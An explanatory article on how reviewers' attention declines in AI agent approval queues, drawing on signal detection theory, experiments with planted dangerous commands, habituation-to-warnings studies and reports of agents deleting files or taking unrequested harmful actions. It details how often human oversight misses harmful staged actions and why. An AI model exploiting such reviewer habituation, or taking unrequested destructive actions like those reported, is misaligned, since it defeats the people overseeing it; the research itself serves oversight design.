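# How reviewers' attention declines in AI approval queues that mix routine notices with decisions

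## What is an AI approval queue, and how is a reviewer's performance measured?

An AI approval queue is the stream of items that an AI system sends to a person, some for information and some for a decision. These queues have spread with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent can read files and write drafts without supervision, but its developers often make it stop and ask before it deletes data, sends a message or spends money. The person who answers is the reviewer. The queue may also include reports of finished work that need no answer.

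An approval queue protects people only if the reviewer notices the occasional request that should be refused. The other items in the queue may make such requests harder to notice. Much of the evidence on whether they do, and by how much, comes from studies of attention in older settings, such as software warnings, laboratory searches for rare targets, hospital inboxes and industrial alarms. There are fewer direct studies of people approving AI actions, and they are recent.

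### One list, two kinds of item

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a small online shop has an agent that manages stock, correspondence and bills. One morning the queue looks like this.

| Time | Item | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Stock count finished, 214 products checked | Nothing |
| 9:05 | Run `python3 setup.py` to install a sales-report tool? | Approve or refuse |
| 9:06 | Yesterday's orders copied to the accounts folder | Nothing |
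| 9:11 | Reply to a customer's complaint, ready to send | Approve or refuse |
| 9:12 | Backup finished | Nothing |
| 9:14 | Pay €480 to the packaging supplier (new account number) | Approve or refuse |

The stock count, the copied orders and the backup are notices, which report something and need no decision. The command, the email and the payment are decision requests. Each asks the owner to approve or refuse a staged action, which the agent has prepared but will not carry out until someone approves it. Suppose the new account number came from a forged email. The payment is then a harmful action, meaning a staged action that a careful, informed reviewer would refuse. It takes up one line, like the backup, and nothing in the layout marks it as different. The prevalence of harmful actions, meaning their share of all items in the stream, is one in six. Without the notices, it would be one in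 three.

People who build agents are familiar with the distinction between notices and decisions. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025), written for the agent-software company LangChain, lists three reasons for an agent to contact its user, which are to notify, to question and to review. An email agent might flag a document that awaits a signature, ask whether the user wants to attend a conference, or submit a drafted message for approval. A question needs an answer but doesn't authorise anything by itself, so it matters less here. LangChain first sent all these messages through the chat program Slack, where users easily lost track of them, and then built an "Agent Inbox" that showed every open exchange in one place. At launch, the inbox sorted items only by time.

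Consumer products now generate both kinds of item too. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes a personal agent that detects a price cut on a television the user has bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that a feature named Wallet lets American subscribers complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

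### Why requests pile up

Agents often ask for approval because the rules that trigger a request are crude. A common rule lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, but makes it ask before doing anything that reaches outside, and plenty of harmless work does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in internal use at the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed the 720 and refused seven. A person reviewing them instead would have answered about a hundred requests for each one the AI reviewer refused.

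For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files or could be made to do so. Most came from issue trackers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the others demonstrate an attack or point out a flaw. The team traced each report to one or more causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 reports.

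In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some products call "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues say users did this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, the command in the shop owner's queue. It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

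These reports show that the failure happens, but 105 out of 290 is not an estimate of how often. People post when something has gone wrong, so nobody counted the harmful actions that reviewers stopped. The 80 cases of automatic approval are also a different kind of failure from an overlooked payment, because the reviewer had already left the queue.

The best descriptions of the reviewers who stay come from software practitioners. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. "There's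 no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast assistant.

The same answers suggest that people ration their attention instead of simply losing it. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said so of unexpected requests. That strategy can miss a dangerous request that looks harmless, such as the forged invoice.

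Even developers who check code carefully often approve agent actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes, not significantly different from the rest. Developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents were no more careful: 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of changed code were more careful with four of the seven types, perhaps because a comparison gives them something concrete to check.

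Both surveys drew on volunteers and recorded what people say they do. Most requests are harmless, so approving one without a close look doesn't necessarily mean approving something harmful. Measuring how well reviewers protect people requires comparing their answers with the right answers.

### Four outcomes and two measures

The standard tool for that comparison is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory's formulas to people who check AI-assisted work.

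Every answer to a decision request has one of four outcomes. If the staged action is harmful, a refusal is a hit and an approval is a miss. If it is harmless, a refusal is a false alarm and an approval is a correct approval. Psychology textbooks call this last outcome a "correct rejection", because the person rejects the idea that a signal is present. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer approves. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses.

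Behind these rates the theory places a simple model of judgement. Each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap, so some harmful requests look safer than some harmless ones. The reviewer refuses whatever exceeds a threshold. Two quantities then determine the results: how far apart the groups lie, and where the reviewer sets the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

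d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.93) is about 1.5. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and it is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell harmful from harmless at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the groups. It is positive when the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before refusing and negative when a little is enough.

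Three reviewers show why both numbers are necessary. The rates for reviewer A come from Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.3% | 30.9% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but B needs stronger evidence before refusing. B therefore approves 31% of harmful actions, compared with 7% for A, but refuses far fewer harmless ones. C misses as many harmful actions as B, but does so because C is poor at telling the two kinds apart. Someone who looked only at the miss rate would give B and C the same remedy. B could catch more harmful actions by refusing more readily, though this would cause more false alarms,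 whereas C needs clearer information or more time with each request. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes, which calls for different remedies from a loss of sensitivity.

These measures have two weaknesses that matter for approval queues. The formula for d′ isolates sensitivity only if both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, an assumption researchers can test with graded ratings of danger but not with plain approve-or-refuse answers. The more practical problem is small numbers. A reviewer who catches ten harmful actions out of ten has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov say seems to work reasonably well, adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of harmful actions, and does the same for false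 alarms and harmless actions. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The result is finite but still imprecise, because with ten harmful actions, one more miss lowers the raw hit rate by ten percentage points.

### Why an approval rate reveals little

Companies can count approvals automatically, so approval rates are the figures most often made public. But they are nearly useless for measuring vigilance when harmful actions are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests contain harmful actions. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves the other 99%. A reviewer who refuses ten requests at random also approves 99%, but has about a 90% chance of catching none of the harmful ones.

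The arithmetic behind this is general. With prevalence p among the requests,

approval rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false alarm rate).

If 1% of requests should be rejected, the approval rate rises by only one percentage point when the miss rate goes from zero to 100%, and a small change in the false alarm rate would hide that rise. The share of correct answers is also a poor measure, because a reviewer who approves every request without reading it is right 99% of the time.

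A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many users click through by reflex, but concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which an attentive user might approve just as often. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is stronger evidence of inattention. It is still not proof, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy or irrelevant rather than harmful.

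OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. But Trębacz and colleagues found that it refused 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Measuring that refusal rate required cases with known answers. Anthropic likewise had to plant dangerous commands to learn that paid testers caught 13.6% of them.

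### Four reasons why detection may fall

At least four mechanisms could explain a drop in a reviewer's hit rate. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, so the reviewer looks less closely at the fiftieth harmless prompt than at the first. The low-prevalence effect is a rise in the miss rate when targets become rare. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection the longer a reviewer keeps monitoring. Overload occurs when more items arrive than the reviewer has time to examine.

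Notices can contribute to all four problems, since they may resemble decision requests, make harmful actions a smaller share of the queue, lengthen the session and take up the reviewer's time. The problems still have different remedies, since a shorter shift, for example, doesn't change how rare harmful actions are.

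## How often do people catch a harmful action that an AI has prepared?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic was about to make "auto mode" the default setting in Claude Code. In this mode, an automated classifier decides whether each command may run, so the user sees far fewer permission prompts. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking a person every time.

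### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

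The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With so many testers, the sampling error in the human figure is only about two percentage points either way.

Having a person check the classifier's work would have stopped few additional commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Both stopped another 137 and let 110 through. Requiring clearance from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

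The 13.6% may be higher or lower than the rate at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them more willing to approve, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Their expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text and paid developers in a chart. Someone who can't easily read shell commands could look closely at a dangerous one and still approve it.

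Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. As a rough illustration, if they refused harmless prompts about 3% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. They would be slightly worse than reviewer C in the earlier table at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and far more reluctant to refuse anything.

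### How much of the failure is decline?

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

This decline explains only a small share of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Ending every session before the fiftieth prompt would therefore have solved little of the problem.

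However, the testers had already answered some prompts in that session when the early figure was measured, and many had presumably clicked through similar ones in other software. Habituation from before the experiment could have lowered the figure, but so could low stakes, weak technical knowledge or a prompt that was hard to interpret. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

The size of the decline is also less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. Anthropic says that the swap came partway through a session, but doesn't give the size of either group or say whether the position was random. Even if it was random within each session, only long sessions have a fiftieth prompt. Testers who approve quickly may get through more prompts, and they might have missed the dangerous command wherever it appeared. A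 better design would assign each tester a position in advance and keep everyone working until they reached it.

It is also unclear whether the testers became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or only less willing to refuse. Suppose again that they refused 3% of harmless prompts early in the session. If that rate stayed the same, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning that they almost lost the ability to tell the two kinds apart. If the rate dropped to 0.5%, their d′ didn't change and only their criterion rose, from about 1.4 to 2.1. As with reviewers B and C, the two cases call for different remedies.

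### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use, where people had their own work at stake. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a fully reversible mistake in the local workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

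Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Users chose the mode themselves, so the comparison was not randomised. Someone about to work on a live database may turn on manual approval because the work is dangerous. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if approval prevented some of them. The sampling may also distort the comparison, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto mode figure would fall without any gain in safety.

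Some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a reviewer seeing them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. A harmful action that ran under such a rule would count against manual approval, even though nobody had approved it individually. The 6.3% is therefore not a miss rate, and it doesn't show how many harmful actions people refused.

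### Misses when harmful items are common

Dangerous commands were rare in Anthropic's experiment, but people also miss harmful items when they are common. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with replies to patients. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of their study, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 simulated patient messages that came with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it.

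On average, physicians left 66.6% of the flawed drafts uncorrected. Each of the four flawed drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. The researchers judged only the edited messages, so physicians may have noticed some of the errors but thought them too minor to fix. With only four flawed drafts, the average also depends heavily on how difficult those four were.

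The flaws included omissions as well as wrong statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that the physicians caught both at about the same rate. By contrast, the automated reviewers that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes could usually tell a note with added or altered content from a clean one, but were close to guessing when a fact was missing. A human check might therefore add more in this setting than it would have in Anthropic's experiment, where people caught almost nothing that the classifier missed.

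Harmful actions were even more common in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), where each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked innocent in isolation. In one, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file several steps earlier.

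Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Others saw the same requests with more information, and did best with a display that restated the user's instructions, traced the file's history and summarised what the action would do.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
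| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Details, instructions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are approximate because they apply the formulas for d′ and c to the pooled answers. They suggest that more information made people better at recognising unsafe requests and more inclined to refuse. Only 20 people used each display, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The larger difference between the first and third suggests that many people approved unsafe requests because the prompt left out information they needed. People shown only a short description could not have found the raw invoice data by reading more carefully.

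Reviewers sometimes miss a fault even when they have the information to find it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 Python programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers could read the code, test it and question the agent, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 usable cases.

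The programmers also rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better indicator of success. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Finding a fault takes time, so this doesn't prove that they would have resolved more faults by looking longer.

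Another two of the six tasks contained an obvious fault that made the checks fail. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. The numbers are small, and programmers who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not.

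Detection may be even lower when people aren't prompted to check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with AI agents under an attacker's influence. The researchers did not present the tasks as a security test. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and 2.7% identified it correctly.

### Do reviewers approve more as they gain experience?

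All of these experiments lasted a single session, but people may review an agent's work for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to public GitHub projects in 2025. The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and analysed the 11,429 reviews they made over about seven months.

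Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and compared approval rates. The rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comparing only the first and last tenths makes the change look larger than it was for most of the period. When each person's history was divided into an earlier and a later part, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

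Yu and colleagues consider habituation, justified trust and a growing backlog as explanations, and favour habituation combined with a growing workload. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (rank correlation −0.56). The researchers argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

That argument treats comments as a measure of effort, but they also reflect how many problems a reviewer finds. Better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if every reviewer read every line. Reviewers also have less reason to comment when they approve a change than when they request changes, so part of the correlation may exist regardless of effort.

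A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against general improvement in the agents as the main cause. The cause is still uncertain because experienced users may also learn which tasks to give an agent and how to instruct it, and so receive better code.

The other check compared the agents' code with code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written code and 30.7% of the agents' code. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards all code. Either habituation to agents or justified trust in them could explain this pattern.

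The evidence for a backlog is that the median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time before anyone opened the request, so reviewers may have spent less time reading even as the wait grew. A backlog may have developed, but reviews that came after a longer wait were not clearly more likely to end in approval, so the evidence that it caused the extra approvals is weak.

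Data from Claude Code offer some support for a more favourable view of experienced users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

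More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users are better at detecting harm. A user who has turned off approval prompts can object only by interrupting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

A randomised experiment can more clearly separate people's trust in an agent from the quality of its advice. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. At points where more than one choice was reasonable, the option the agent favoured was picked at random. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time, which better advice can't explain because the agent's preference was random. The result shows how strongly an agent can steer a decision. But deferring was fairly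 harmless here because the alternatives were also reasonable, so the result doesn't show how often the analysts would have accepted a damaging choice.

Researchers would need to know how many faults got through code review to tell habituation from justified trust. If reviewers were becoming careless, they should approve a larger share of the faulty changes as they gain experience. If the agents' code was improving, approvals could rise while that share stayed the same. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not make this comparison.

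### What the results have in common

These studies measure different things. Anthropic's experiment measured the share of people who caught one unexpected danger, but not how consistently any one person would catch such dangers. Biro and colleagues gave each physician several chances to catch errors and counted those that remained in the final message. Yu and colleagues tracked how the same people's decisions changed over months, but did not report a miss rate.

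| Study | Reviewers | Share of items that were harmful | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 testers | One prompt per session | 86% | Not reported |
| Biro and colleagues, as summarised by the PcMED Project | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | 67% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden faults | 36 programmers | 2 of 6, plus 2 with obvious faults | 61% | Not reported |
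| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55% | 8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 400 code reviewers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the table, miss rates are lower in studies where harmful items were more common. The low-prevalence effect would produce this pattern, but so could any of the other differences between the studies, which include the people, the tasks, the stakes and the difficulty of the errors. None of the experiments varied how many notices people received alongside the decisions, so the miss rates can't be used to estimate how much of the failure comes from mixing the two.

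## Do routine notices teach people to ignore the warnings that resemble them?

*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people saw a web browser security warning either at the start of a task or after 14 routine notices. The notices made people more likely to dismiss a warning that looked similar. When the warning looked most like the notices, the share of people who went ahead instead of taking the safer option rose from about 25% to 46%.

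### How habituation spreads

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, explain habituation with a theory from neurobiology. When a person first sees something, the brain forms a model of it. The brain automatically compares what the person sees later with that model, and the person pays less attention to whatever matches. Attention recovers when something doesn't match. This process saves effort, because most things people see repeatedly are unimportant, and it happens without anyone deciding to be careless.

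People can get used to a warning even when its subject is alarming. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to security warnings had weakened by the second showing. Their response weakened more for security warnings than for images of ordinary software.

People habituated to a message can also overlook a change in its text. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third. Anthropic's testers faced a similar change, but they had to judge the new text as well as notice it.

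In all these cases, people habituated to the same kind of message that they later overlooked. Generalization of habituation is the spread of habituation from one stimulus to others that resemble it. Through it, a person could be habituated to a warning they have never seen, because it looks like harmless notices they have dismissed many times. This is plausible in software because companies such as Apple and Microsoft encourage developers to give dialog boxes a consistent look. Researchers had suspected such an effect for years before Vance and colleagues set out to measure it.

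### Fourteen notices and one warning

The team recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman on a web page was a photograph or an animation, and each wrong answer appeared to cost them five cents of a 50-cent bonus. They used their own computers, and the team told them that the pages came from outside websites and carried the usual risks. The pages were actually harmless screenshots, and everyone received the full bonus.

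After each picture, a small box reported the person's score. It asked for no decision, but people had to click "continue" to reach the next picture. A security warning, apparently triggered by the web page, appeared in place of one of these notices. Half the participants saw the warning after their first picture, before any notice, and the others after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 notices. The task ended after the warning, so nobody answered more than one.

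The researchers also varied how closely the warning resembled the notice. A request for the user's location looked most like the notice, followed by a request to install a browser add-on. Two other messages looked quite different. One offered to save a program file, and the other offered to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small programs that can carry malicious code. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. The researchers randomly assigned participants to ten groups of about 60, one for each combination of the two positions and five items.

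The duck was a test to distinguish fatigue from habituation. A tired person should respond faster or less carefully to anything that appears, but a habituated person should still pay normal attention to something completely unfamiliar.

### What people clicked

Vance and colleagues report their results as odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of clicking through the location request were 0.33 when it came first, a probability of 0.33 / 1.33, or 25%. After 14 notices the odds were 2.6 times as high, about 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. The same conversion gives the other percentages below.

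| Message | Clicked through when shown first | Clicked through after 14 notices | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Add-on installation | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
| Save a program file | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The result for the location request is fairly secure because its whole confidence interval lies above 1. The result for the add-on is weaker because its interval includes 1. It was statistically significant (p = 0.047) only in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

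Clicks on the two dissimilar messages did not change reliably, but this is weak evidence that notices had no effect on them. Only about two people in each group of 60 went ahead and saved the program file, so the data are compatible with anything from a sevenfold fall in the odds of saving it to a sevenfold rise.

The experiment also can't show that appearance alone made the difference, because the four messages differed in content. People were wary of the program file from the start, perhaps because saving a program made no sense in the middle of a picture task. They might have stayed wary even if its box had looked just like the notices. The researchers tested each message separately, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between the similar and dissimilar pairs only near the usual threshold for significance. Showing the same request in two different styles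 would better isolate the effect of appearance.

The study also had no group that classified 15 pictures without notices in between. People who saw the warning late had classified more pictures as well as dismissed more notices. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click, and that either could have made them more likely to ignore the warning.

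### Did people pay less attention?

Besides the clicks, the researchers recorded two signs of attention: reaction time, which is how long the person took to respond after a message appeared, and mouse speed, which is how fast the pointer moved across the message. The team's earlier work links faster movement to weaker attention.

The reaction times broadly support the idea that resemblance matters. According to the fitted model, people who had dismissed 14 notices answered the location request in about 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for those who saw it first. For the add-on request, the time fell from 4.9 to 4.2 seconds. Responses to the spreadsheet message didn't get faster, and the small change for the duck could be due to chance. Both results count against fatigue as the explanation. The researchers treat the reaction time for the program file as unchanged, but it fell from about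 4.5 to 4.0 seconds (p = 0.021), which would normally count as significant.

Mouse speeds support some carry-over from notices to warnings, but not the claim that resemblance increases it. Across the four messages, the pointer moved 37% faster after 14 notices, while its speed over the duck didn't reliably change. The published estimates for each message imply that speed rose most for the program file and least for the location request, the opposite of the order expected if resemblance increased carry-over. This may be because people initially moved the pointer only about a third as fast over the program-file message as over the location request, which left more room to speed up. Vance and colleagues nevertheless cite the mouse speeds as evidence for resemblance.

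Answers to a survey after the task fit their view better. Among people who had dismissed 14 notices, those shown the add-on request were about 16 times as likely as those shown either dissimilar message to say they hadn't noticed it.

### Changing the look or the action

The team later ran two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. In *The Fog of Warnings*, a journal article with the same main title as their earlier paper, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) conclude that habituation to everyday notices does carry over to security warnings. The abstract reports that the carry-over can be reduced by making warnings look different from notices and by making people respond to them differently. The field experiments make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to hurried online workers sorting pictures. The finding on appearance also supports resemblance as a cause more firmly than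 the 2019 comparison of four unrelated messages did.

In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, an earlier plan for a brain-imaging experiment, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues argue that people learn a routine for responding to notices as well as what notices look like. When a box appears, they move the pointer to a button and click, and once they know this routine they can complete it before reading the text. A different response might help, and the researchers proposed a slider or a swipe for warnings so that the practised click would no longer work. Anthony Vance, who led the warning studies, has suggested more elaborate gestures, such as smashing virtual glass with a hammer, according to Temple University's Fox School in *Tuning out security warnings*.

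A slider could also reduce risky approvals simply because it takes more work. Kirwan and colleagues mention this as a separate benefit, since people often choose whatever is easiest. In an approval queue, d′ should rise if the slider makes reviewers read, but if it only makes approval tedious, their criterion may fall while d′ stays the same. An experiment would need to include harmless requests with the same slider to tell these effects apart.

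The 2025 article also argues that the carry-over happens unconsciously, so it may affect even people who know that a warning isn't a notice. This is consistent with the 2019 survey, in which people reported more concern about most of the security messages than about the score notices, whether they had seen the message early or late. A reviewer who can correctly explain what a red label means may still pay it little attention.

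### Does the effect last beyond one session?

An unusual warning might work only until people get used to it. To test this, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an Android app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

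The right answer was easy to recognise. The instructions told students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and 37% included a forbidden permission.

Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% after three weeks, even though the dangerous requests were common and the workload was light. Other students saw polymorphic warnings, whose appearance changed from one showing to the next. The researchers made 16 versions, half animated, and rotated them in sets of four. This group's rejection rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

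The design changed for safe and risky apps alike, so it gave no clue about which to reject, but the changes seem to have kept the students reading. Because the researchers assigned the designs at random, the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence that a familiar appearance caused much of the 32-point decline. Changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of it.

The remaining decline has several possible explanations. Students may have habituated to the changing designs too, or grown tired of a daily chore in which rejecting an app meant choosing another. They may also have learned that breaking the rule had no visible consequences, since the researchers had checked that all the apps were safe. The published results don't include how often students rejected apps that the rule allowed, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from students getting worse at recognizing the apps they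 should reject and how much from their growing more reluctant to reject any app.

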